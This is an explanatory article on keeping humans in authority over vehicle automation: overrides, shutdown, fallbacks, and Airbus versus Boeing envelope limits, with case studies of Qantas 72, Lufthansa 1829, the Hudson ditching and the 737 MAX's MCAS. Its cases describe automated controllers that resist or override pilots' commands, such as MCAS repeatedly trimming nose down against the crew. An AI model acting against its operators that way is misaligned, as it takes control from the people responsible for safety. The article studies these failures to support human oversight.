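# Human control and shutdown principles for AI systems in safety-critical vehicles

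## What it means for a human to keep authority over a vehicle's automation

Vehicle automation is machinery or software that does part of the driving or flying in place of a person. The idea is older than powered flight. According to Charles Billings's NASA report on airliner cockpits, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device for aircraft in 1891, and Orville Wright won the Collier Trophy in 1913 for flying hands-off with an automatic stabiliser. By the 1930s, the report adds, long-distance pilots considered the autopilot essential. Airliners now fly most of a route under computer control. Some cars steer and brake for themselves, and many drones and rockets have nobody aboard who could take the controls.

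Automated vehicle systems react faster than people and do not tire. They also go wrong, sometimes through a fault and sometimes by working as designed in a situation the design did not suit. Billings put the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore in the second group, because the automation did what its designers intended but was in the wrong mode for the situation. Engineers and regulators have therefore developed principles for keeping people in charge. They developed most of these principles for conventional automation, whose rules engineers write by hand, but the principles must now also work for controllers that get their behaviour from machine learning.

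### The basic terms

*Authority* is the right to decide what the vehicle does and to have that decision prevail. A captain who diverts because a passenger is ill exercises authority, even if the autopilot flies the whole diversion. *Permission* is narrower and belongs to the machine. It sets when an automated function may start, what it may move, how far and for how long, and who can stop it. Ordinary cruise control has permission to work the throttle from when the driver sets a speed until the driver brakes, but not to steer.

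An *override* is a human action that prevails over the automation's command while both are active. For large helicopters, *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the US online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. *Shutdown* removes an automated function, or the whole vehicle, from operation. For airliners, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires that each pilot be able to quickly disengage the autopilot and the autothrust, which controls engine power.

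In the cockpit, overriding an autopilot is different from disconnecting it. A pilot who pulls against a live autopilot is still sharing the controls with it, and the autopilot may keep trimming the tail the other way, so that the aircraft pitches sharply when the pilot lets go. A pilot who presses the disconnect button has sole control of the aircraft and needs to know it. Under the airliner rule set out by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies override force, and each pilot must get a distinct visible and audible warning after any disengagement.

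*Predictability* means that the operator can foresee what the automation will do next. A pilot who selects 10,000 feet expects the autopilot to start levelling off shortly before that height, because it has always done so and the display shows that the levelling mode is waiting to engage. *Deference* means that the automation tends to yield to human commands and not to displace human judgement. A car's lane-keeping system defers when it stops steering towards the middle of the lane once the driver signals a lane change.

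### Billings's argument from responsibility

By 1991 airline accident rates had been level or falling for two decades, but Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, saw a new class of accident in the reports, which arose from how crews and automation interacted. The US airlines' trade body had complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine, and Billings tried to supply one. He started from the legal rule that the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, treated it as an axiom, and derived requirements for the machine from it.

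A person who is responsible for the outcome must be in command. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that do the flying. The pilot must also be informed about both the flight and the automation, because involvement without that information is close to guesswork. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation because it can fail, and Billings warned that digital computers are likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times. Automated systems must also be predictable, because pilots recognise a fault as a departure from their mental model of how a system normally behaves. If the normal behaviour is erratic, a fault is hard to distinguish from it.

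Billings added that the automation should monitor the pilot, since people make mistakes too. He also held that the pilot needs to know what the automation is set to do, and that the automation needs data on what the pilot intends. For example, shutting off fuel to both engines of a twin-engine airliner in flight is almost certainly a mistake, and crews had done it at least twice. A computer with the right information could prompt the crew to confirm the action before it takes effect.

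A fully autonomous vehicle is not "human-centered" by Billings's definition, because no person has a critical role once the design is finished, but a remotely controlled aircraft is, because somebody still manages the flight. Billings drew on accident and incident reports and on 35 years among pilots and controllers, and he called many elements of the document arguable. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, still cites Billings as a source for its requirements.

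Involvement is the step most open to doubt. Billings's own cases show how easily it lapses. After an engine failure on a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific, the crew missed several visible signs that the autopilot was working at its limits. At Detroit and Dallas, two crews apparently took off without checking the aircraft's configuration, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. Billings thought years of reliable warnings may have changed how pilots behaved. He suggested that automation might propose an action and wait for the pilot's consent, whereas many systems act unless the pilot objects. But he admitted nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory.

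### Accountable, subordinate, predictable

Billings also listed attributes that good automation should have, and conceded that the words sound like descriptions of a person. Designers can still turn each attribute into something they can build and test.

Accountability means that the pilot can get a justification for what the automation does, in terms that make sense to a pilot. Nobody can weigh an explanation in the seconds before a collision, but the system can give some of the information earlier. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, points out nearby traffic before it calls for a manoeuvre. Where that isn't possible, pilots have to learn the system's rules well enough beforehand to understand and accept the action when it comes.

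Subordination means that the automation takes command only in situations defined in advance, and that the pilot can easily countermand it even then. Billings reported several lapses, including an approach mode that occasionally turned aircraft away from the runway and a descent mode that ran the engines at idle without regard to the minimum safe altitude. Some engine controllers also cut an overspeeding engine to idle regardless of the state of the other engines, and the crew could not lock the feature out, a design Billings called potentially insubordinate. He wanted control automation "delimited in its authority", so that it could not stall the aircraft, fly it too fast or hit the ground unless the pilot expressly told it to, and perhaps not even then.

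The same principle made Billings wary of limits on the pilot. A *hard limit* is one that normal control inputs cannot exceed, while a *soft limit* yields to a deliberate, stronger input. He preferred soft limits. The crew of one wide-body airliner had needed an abrupt turn at 50 degrees of bank to avoid a collision. In several other incidents, pilots had saved the aircraft by exceeding its legal load limits, though the aircraft was damaged.

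Automation has to look predictable to the pilot as well as be predictable, and Billings noted that the two are not always the same. In one of his examples, some high-performance aircraft climbed so fast towards the selected altitude that pilots doubted the autopilot would stop the climb in time. They intervened to slow the climb, but this cancelled the altitude-capture function, which had been working properly, and the aircraft then did not level off.

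He also saw that predictability is at odds with adaptability, and expected the conflict to worsen as automation became more "intelligent". He held that pilots should know the whole range of allowable behaviour and treat anything outside it as a fault. Machine learning has difficulty meeting this strict standard because a learned controller has no set of written rules that a pilot could study, so the pilot has less on which to base a mental model. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts conventional automation, whose output is deterministic and predictable, with AI systems, whose output is probabilistic, uncertain and dependent on context. That contrast is a little too sharp, because the altitude-capture function was conventional automation and still surprised people, while a trained network that engineers freeze before installation can return the same output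 for the same input every time.

### Why deference is wider than an override

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, argue that a good override is only half of what keeps automation subordinate to people. One of their fourteen design rules, "Defer to People", starts from Billings's premise that users are responsible for what the system does and so must be able to take full control of it. The rule requires that users' commands prevail. The Boeing 737 MAX is the obvious example of failure, because its automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots. The rule also concerns users' judgement, because automation shapes what people notice and consider, and a person it has misled may never use the override.

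Suppose a cockpit aid ranks airports for an emergency landing and hides the ones it has rejected. The captain can still override the aid and choose any airport, but may not think of one it has hidden. If the aid used an outdated weather report, a hidden airport could be the best choice.

Jalaeian and colleagues give designers a scale of assertiveness, which measures how strongly a technology influences its user. The scale runs from doing nothing to displaying information neutrally, highlighting some of it, recommending a course of action, interrupting the user until they acknowledge a message, blocking all further work until some condition holds, and finally taking control outright. Anything that filters information or draws an inference, including AI, is at least moderately assertive. The researchers advise using as little assertiveness as the task allows, because a forceful message that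 is wrong can badly degrade human performance. But a quiet display may go unnoticed when the user has only seconds to act.

People also need both the ability and the time to monitor the automation and intervene. A crew too busy with other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions it could not have controlled, and an override gives the crew very little authority without time to use it. These rules are based on a review of 120 articles and on comments from eight practitioners in one round and thirteen in the next. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of how well the rules work in practice.

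### Why nobody can simply switch off a moving vehicle

Intervention helps only if it leaves the vehicle in a tolerable state. A train can usually reach one by stopping, because the rails hold it on its path, a driver or a signalling system can brake it to a halt, and it needs no power to stay where it is. On many trains, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so even a burst pipe stops the train. This is *fail-safe* design in its simplest sense, in which the failure itself leads to a safe state.

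An aircraft in flight has no such state to fall into. It stays up only while it moves through the air, and it stays under control only while someone or something works its control surfaces. Pressing the autopilot disconnect is safe because a pilot is there to fly. Switching off every system at once would leave nobody flying. (A car lies somewhere between: it can stop, though not safely in every place.)

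The *fallback* is important because it controls the vehicle after a person overrides or shuts down an automated function, or after the function fails. When the fallback is a pilot, designers can make the automation fail-passive, so that it drops out without disturbing the flight path. Billings warned that if the aircraft is flying steadily when the automation fails, nothing visible changes and for a while no one is in charge, which is why disconnect warnings are loud.

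*Fail-operational* design goes further and keeps the function running after a fault. Billings describes the usual method, in which several computers do the same calculation and a comparison unit checks the results. With two computers, a difference in results reveals a fault but not which computer is wrong, so the system has to hand over to the crew. With three, the system can exclude the computer whose result differs and continue with the other two. If a second fault then occurs, the system has to hand over.

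In aviation, the meaning of "fail-safe" has broadened to include continued operation after a failure. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on system safety, uses the term for designs in which major failure conditions are improbable and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. It lists redundancy or backup systems that allow "continued function" after a failure among the means of achieving this, and states that one technique alone is seldom adequate. The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, retains a section on the concept. Stopping a train often makes it safe, but an aircraft in flight needs some working means of control until it lands.

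The fallback also limits what the automation may do while it is working. Billings held that nobody should use automation to configure an aircraft, or to load the whole system, beyond what people could manage if the automation failed. This restriction is substantial when the fallback is a tired person at night.

### Final authority and undelegated responsibility

Aviation law gives final authority over an aircraft to a person, the pilot in command. Under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any operating rule in that part of the code to the extent needed, and must send a written report if the FAA asks for one. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United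 Nations agency for air travel, has an equivalent rule in Annex 2 to its founding convention. The annex, *Rules of the Air*, gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition of the aircraft and makes the pilot responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence on final authority word for word.

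Legal rules can give a pilot authority over an aircraft, but only the aircraft's design can ensure that the pilot is able to exercise it. If a computer holds the elevator where the pilot does not want it, the pilot still has legal authority but cannot use it to move the elevator.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, observed in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026) that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She objected that designers give the machine more and more of the work and leave the human to watch it, catch subtle problems in time and take over at once, often in situations the human rarely practises. She argued that people are bad at this, a point a National Research Council report had already made in 1951. In an earlier talk, summarised in Volpe's *Rethinking the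 Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), she said that pilots fly by hand for two to seven minutes on an average flight.

In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) tried to measure the workload created by splitting authority from responsibility. They define authority as the requirement to carry out a task, which is closer to a permission than to final authority in law, and responsibility as accountability for the result. A mismatch arises when one party does the task and another answers for it. They simulated three airliners and one controller on the approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, under 25 combinations of authority and responsibility. Each mismatch added monitoring work for the responsible party. With that work included, the total demand on a crew or controller depended more on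 who was responsible for the tasks than on who did them.

Part of that result follows from the set-up, since the program created a monitoring action at every mismatch and its simulated people never made mistakes or ran late. The result shows how much hidden monitoring work there can be, but not how well a real person would do it. Still, it challenges the weakest point in Billings's argument. He reasoned that a responsible pilot must be able to monitor the automation. Pritchett agrees that the pilot is responsible but doubts that people can do the monitoring.

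She does not conclude that pilots should be removed. By her account, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and crews deal with them quietly, so accident statistics include pilots' failures but not their far more numerous successes. She wants automation that reports what it is doing, detects when it is near its limits and signals for help. That would relieve the human of some of the monitoring, but probably not all of it. Automation can signal for help only with problems it can detect, and Jalaeian and colleagues hold that it cannot reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong. A car with mud on its sensors, for example, may register obstacles on a clear road.

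### The questions that define a permission

General labels are of little use in deciding how much a machine may do, as William Kaliardos of the FAA argues in *Enough Fluff* (2022). He writes that when the agency approves an aircraft design, specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions one by one rather than applying levels of automation, which hide the details that matter. Whatever categories regulators use elsewhere, six questions define a particular permission. They can be illustrated with an airliner's autopilot.

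1. What starts it? A pilot engages the autopilot. Other functions start by themselves when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and then a faulty sensor can start them too.
2. What may it move? The autopilot works the flight controls. Engine power belongs to the autothrust, which has its own permission and its own disconnect.
3. How far may it move it? Designers cap the bank angle that the autopilot can command and the force that it can apply, which is also what lets a pilot overpower it.
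4. For how long? The autopilot may run for hours. A function that acts for two seconds and then lets go is a different proposition, even if it moves the same surface just as far, provided that it cannot start again straight away.
5. Who can stop it, and how quickly? Either pilot can, with a quick disengagement control. The answer is worth less if the crew does not know that the function is running.
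6. What takes over afterwards? For the autopilot it is the pilots, who may have flown by hand for only a few minutes that day and who need a moment to work out what the aircraft is doing.

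## Airbus and Boeing flight controls: may the computer refuse the pilot?

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a machine may ever refuse a human command. A pilot can overpower or disconnect an autopilot. Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988 also carry software that keeps working while the pilot flies by hand, and in normal operation the pilot cannot override it. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets only as much lift as the wing can safely deliver. The Boeing 777 has similar software, but its limits are soft, meaning the pilot can exceed them. Both systems are conventional automation.

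### From the pilot's hand to the tail

In older airliners, cables run from the cockpit to the hydraulic valves that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire replaces most of the cables with computers and electrical signals. NTSB (2025), an online copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Hudson River ditching, describes how this works on the A320. The pilot moves a sidestick, flight computers process the movement, and their signals drive hydraulic actuators on the elevators, ailerons and spoilers. A *control law* is the relationship between the stick input and the aircraft's response.

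Because the pilot's commands pass through a computer, the computer can reduce them. *Envelope protection* uses this ability to keep the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and load. Airbus (2023) lists limits on angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank angle, roll rate and vertical load, plus a low-energy function that can add engine thrust.

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift until the wing reaches a critical angle, where the airflow breaks up and lift falls, which is called a stall. An A330 normally cruises at about 2 to 3 degrees, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the report on Qantas flight 72 by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Three small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by swinging into line with the airflow. Each vane is wired to its own air-data unit, and the flight computers compare the three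 readings 25 times a second.

The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how the A321 uses such readings to prevent a stall. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, AlphaProt, the stick position sets the angle of attack. The computers return the aircraft to AlphaProt if the pilot lets go of the stick, and hold it at a higher angle, AlphaMax, if the pilot pulls fully back. Both angles shrink as the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. On the flight the BFU examined, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax 5.8 degrees at Mach 0.675.

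All this applies in *normal law*. After certain failures, the computers switch to *alternate law*, which lacks stall protection and some other protections. Further failures lead to *direct law*, in which the control surfaces follow the stick and no protections remain. Airbus limits are therefore hard only while enough equipment and data pass the computers' checks.

### What each maker claims for its design

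Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter from inside the company, distinguishes envelope "protection", which deters the pilot, from envelope "limiting", which stops the pilot. (Airbus uses "protection" for what Bartley would call limiting.) If a 777 pilot tries to roll past a preset bank angle, a motor makes the control wheel much heavier, but the pilot can still turn it by pushing harder. The control column likewise stiffens when the pilot flies too slowly or too fast. Trim has a hard limit, though, so the pilot cannot trim the aircraft to hold a speed outside the set range. The trade magazine Airways reports that Boeing kept the protections that pilots can override on the 787 and the 747-8.

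Boeing argues that an airliner should behave the way pilots expect from their training and experience. Pilots can feel from the force on the wheel that they are leaving the normal flight envelope, and they decide whether to continue.

Airbus begins its case for flight envelope protection with the accident record. Loss of control in flight was long a leading cause of accidents, and it can happen when an aircraft leaves its flight envelope and the crew corrects too late or not at all. Airbus holds that protection lets the pilot use the aircraft's best performance with less risk of exceeding its limits. For example, a pilot who meets a violent downdraught near the ground can pull fully back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall.

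Some Airbus pilots were unconvinced. Aviation Today (1999) quoted Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, on the limit of 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal pull of gravity. Rogers granted that loads above 3.8 g may damage the structure, but added that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". With soft limits, a pilot facing a mountain could pull 5 g. (Auto-GCAS, a system on some fighters, makes the escape manoeuvre itself.)

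Rogers's point is strong for load limits but weak for angle-of-attack limits. Overloading a wing may bend it, but it turns the aircraft more sharply. Pulling past the critical angle reduces lift, so a pilot who overrides a stall limit climbs less. The two limits also matter at different speeds. Lift at a given angle grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft at speed V with a level-flight stall speed of Vₛ can pull roughly (V/Vₛ)² g before it stalls. It can reach 2.5 g only above about 1.6 times its stall speed. On a slow approach at 1.3 times stall speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, so the aircraft cannot reach the extra load that Rogers wanted. The rescues that Billings cited in favour of soft limits did not depend on exceeding a stall limit.

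### Qantas 72: one faulty unit out of three

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew began getting contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. Two minutes later the nose dropped. The captain pulled back immediately, but the stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. A second, shallower drop came less than three minutes after the first. This time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

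The ATSB counted at least 119 injured among the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling in the first drop. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone.

The 737 MAX had a function that acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The A330's computers compared three, which should have protected against one faulty sensor. For most measurements, they used the middle value, which one faulty unit cannot shift far. This was less reliable for angle of attack because two of the sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, those two could agree on a wrong value, and the computers would use it instead of the correct one from the left. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used the third as a check. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle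 value, the computers held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

The flaw was that when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next sample without comparing it with the other vanes or limiting how far the value could jump. On Qantas 72, a second false spike occurred at that moment. It read 50.6 degrees while the healthy vane read 2.3, giving an average of about 26. In Airbus's simulations, these values reproduced the recorded elevator movement.

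The computers commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The angle-of-attack protection contributed only 4 degrees, and a related function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed the other 6. An average angle-of-attack reading above 30 degrees would have put the aircraft into alternate law, which would have removed the protection's 4 degrees but not the other 6, so the false reading was close to the worst possible.

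Other restrictions on the software limited the danger. The pitch-up function works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up. Below 500 feet, the angle-of-attack protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike lasted that long. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

The crew had little chance of diagnosing the fault. Messages scrolled past faster than the pilots could deal with them, and the one that would have identified the faulty air data did not appear in time. The pilots followed the actions on the display, but these did not prevent the second drop. They landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first drop. On a flight two years earlier, the same unit had failed in the same way without disturbing the aircraft's flight. That crew noticed a faint fault light and switched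 off the air-data part of the unit, and the warnings stopped.

Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to respond to this kind of failure by switching off the affected unit's air-data and inertial parts. European and Australian regulators made the procedure mandatory that November. Airbus then rewrote the software without the 1.2-second hold. The ATSB traced the flaw to the early 1990s, when engineers redesigned the calculation to fix a different problem found in flight tests. They did not find the flaw in their reviews, simulations or tests.

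### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvote a good one

Redundancy failed more simply on Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people aboard on 5 November 2014. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, vanes 1 and 2 froze at readings close to 4.5 degrees. The third vane still worked, but the computers eventually rejected it because the other two agreed.

A reading of 4.5 degrees was harmless while the aircraft was slow, but as the aircraft accelerated, AlphaProt fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot after noticing odd speed indications, the protection took effect and lowered the nose. With working vanes, the measured angle falls as the nose comes down and the computers stop lowering it, but a frozen vane's reading stays the same. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) explains that if the dive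 also raises the Mach number, AlphaProt falls further and the nose-down order continues.

Over 15 seconds the co-pilot moved the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, yet the descent steepened to 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, the co-pilot remarked on the weak response, and the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below the top of its climb, and nobody was hurt. The commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

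No procedure in the crew's handbook fitted the situation. According to the BFU, the pilots reset two computers without effect and then exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. They switched off air-data unit 3, the one with the working vane, and switched it back on when nothing changed. The technicians then studied the readings the aircraft had transmitted and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. At 08:59, almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off unit 2. The flight computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source and dropped to alternate law, which turned off the protection. The pilots could stop pulling, and the autopilot worked again.

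They had shut down the protection indirectly, by cutting off its data. According to Bartley, a 777 crew can do so more directly, with a switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the primary flight computers, which run the envelope protection.

Airbus turned the improvised remedy into a procedure the following month. EASA (2014), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made it mandatory on 9 December, and the FAA followed a day later. If the nose keeps dropping and the crew cannot stop it with the stick, they must immediately turn off two of the three air-data units. The FAA warned that in the worst case the nose can keep dropping even with the stick held fully back. Its order covered 953 aircraft and cost an estimated $85 per aircraft for an hour's work on the flight manual.

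This gives the pilots back their authority, but they must tell a false activation from a real one while the aircraft is diving. A crew that mistakes a real activation for a false one removes a working protection when it is needed.

Frozen vanes can also keep the protection from triggering. In November 2008, water froze inside two angle-of-attack sensors of an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan and stopped their vanes from moving, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew later stalled the aircraft at low altitude, and nobody survived. Albright (2016) partly blames the corrupted readings, which made the aircraft behave differently from what pilots expect in normal law. Albright also blames the lack of formal training and a set test procedure, which encouraged the crew to improvise.

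### The Hudson ditching: what protection gave and what it withheld

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, struck birds after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived, five of them with serious injuries.

Without engine power, the captain had one chance to flare, or raise the nose to slow the descent just before the water. The nose had to come up enough to soften the impact without stalling the aircraft. The protection let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall, according to a passage of the NTSB's analysis that a pilots' forum reproduces in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*.

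The same passage also describes a drawback. In the last 50 feet, the computers weakened the captain's nose-up commands even though the wing was below its maximum angle of attack. The aircraft touched down at between 13 and 14 degrees, and the maximum at that weight and flap setting was 17.5. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* uses the blunter phrase "inhibited the flare".

The aircraft stopped short of its published maximum angle of attack. The NTSB explains that under certain conditions, additional features can reduce the stick's effect and keep the aircraft from reaching that angle. Airbus's training did not cover these features, and the captain, who had 4,765 hours on the A320, had no reason to expect them. A spoken low-energy warning might have alerted the pilots to their low speed, but it never sounded because ground-proximity alerts take priority over it.

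The NTSB found that training on these features would help pilots understand how the aircraft responds in pitch, and recommended that the FAA require Airbus operators to provide it. The training would make the aircraft more predictable to pilots without changing the computer's authority. This seems reasonable, because a soft limit would have let the captain use the remaining 3.5 degrees, but also exceed them and stall just above the river.

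### Wrong sensors, wrong pilots and the accident record

A hard limit is safe only if its inputs are correct, as Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 show. A soft limit relies on the pilot to respond correctly. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that the aircraft was losing speed, and its high-angle-of-attack protection activated. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, lists no injuries or damage. A soft limit would have stiffened the controls, and the outcome would then have depended on whether the crew understood why.

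Soft limits, like hard ones, rely on sensors, so a false reading could stiffen the controls against a pilot who is flying correctly. The pilot can overcome the resistance, but needs the strength and confidence to do so. A hard limit may also fail even when its sensor readings are correct. HMG Aerospace reported an EASA directive on the A320neo's angle-of-attack protection, whose "reduced efficiency" could let the nose rise too far during certain manoeuvres.

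Accident statistics support envelope protection in general far better than they support choosing hard limits over soft ones, or the reverse. Airbus credits the latest generations of protected airliners with an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents, but it counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the protected aircraft, so the figure doesn't show which company's approach is safer. It also compares newer aircraft with older ones, which differ in many ways besides their limits. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes an industry safety programme that called for protection in new designs "using hard or soft limits".

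The harmful failures are also too rare to compare. The ATSB found that false data from a single unit had pitched an A330 or A340 down once in more than 28 million flight hours. That is about 3.6 times per 100 million hours, within the range that certification guidance allows for a hazardous failure. But with only one event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours to one in five million. If Boeing's fleet had no such event over a similar period, that would prove little.

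Accident reports also leave out most of the successes. If a heavier control wheel keeps a pilot inside the envelope, or a hard limit prevents a stall, the flight may never appear in a report. A fair comparison would count every flight on which a crew reached a limit, whatever happened next. Airlines' routine flight recordings could supply some of those counts, but combining them is difficult. When the BFU collected operators' analyses of how often angle-of-attack sensors stick, the operators had used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know.

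## Boeing 737 MAX: automation that kept acting against the pilots

On the Boeing 777, a pilot can exceed the computer's limits by pushing harder. The 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, had a function that pilots could not override this way. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose by moving the tail. It stopped when the pilot countered it, but could start again five seconds later. MCAS was conventional automation, and it worked as its designers had specified on two flights that crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

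### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The MAX is an older 737 design reworked to use larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to lift the nose when the wing was at a high angle of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, gives two reasons why this mattered. Certification rules did not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it. In response, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS.

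A 737 pilot can pitch the aircraft in two ways. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the rear edge of the tail. Switches on the control wheel run an electric motor that tilts the whole horizontal tail, or stabiliser. Pilots use the motor to *trim*, that is, to set the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without force on the column. MCAS used the same motor to trim the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack passed a threshold.

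The MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side and two flight control computers. MCAS ran in only one computer at a time, and that computer read only the vane on its own side, so one bad vane could trigger it. The computers alternated from flight to flight, starting with the left one after power-up. By contrast, the Qantas 72 aircraft had three vanes, and a bad reading got past them only because of an obscure software flaw.

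Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser only a limited amount, and the pilots could stop it at any moment with the trim switches. But using the switches also reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose down again by up to the full amount. The designers had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance. If a pilot trimmed only part of the way back, each cycle left the stabiliser further nose down. There was no limit on the total movement across activations, and according to KNKT, two full activations without correction could take the stabiliser to its nose-down stop.

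### How the limit grew from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, one activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft needed more nose-down trim at low speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit stayed at about 0.65 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so the longest possible activation rose from just over two seconds to about nine.

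Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, meaning one that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure in the next more serious category, "hazardous", may occur only once in ten million hours, and meeting that limit generally requires two sensors. Because of the "major" rating, Boeing also did not have to do two detailed analyses, one that traces each component failure to its effects and one that works back from an accident to its possible causes.

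Boeing reviewed the classification after raising the limit and kept it, reasoning that high speed was the worst case and that the high-speed limit had hardly changed. KNKT contradicts itself on whether pilots tried the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator. It writes in one passage that they did and rated it "minor", and in another that they simulated only 0.6 degrees. Boeing did not test repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected the pilot to correct each one with trim.

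Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the agency's flight-control specialists may not have known about the limit. That month, Boeing also began proposing to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the two 737 models. It argued that MCAS worked in the background and needed no new procedure, and the FAA agreed.

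The angle-of-attack vane was fairly reliable. Boeing reported 25 stall-warning activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per ten million hours. KNKT estimated a rate ten times higher for the MAX, but based it on a single failure. At either rate, one vane comfortably met the standard for a major failure. The error was in classifying the failure as major, which Boeing did because it expected pilots to deal with the consequences. That classification allowed it to rely on one sensor.

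### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a repaired left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, could not confirm that the engineer had tested it successfully, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft. A cockpit message should have warned the pilots that the two vanes disagreed, but a software error on the MAX made the message work only with an optional display. Only about a fifth of airlines bought that display, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

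That evening a different crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the faulty vane. MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the pilots worked out what was happening and cut power to the trim motor. They landed safely. They logged the disagreeing speeds and altitudes but not the continuous stall warning or the checklist that had solved the problem. The report, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, lists that omission as a contributing factor.

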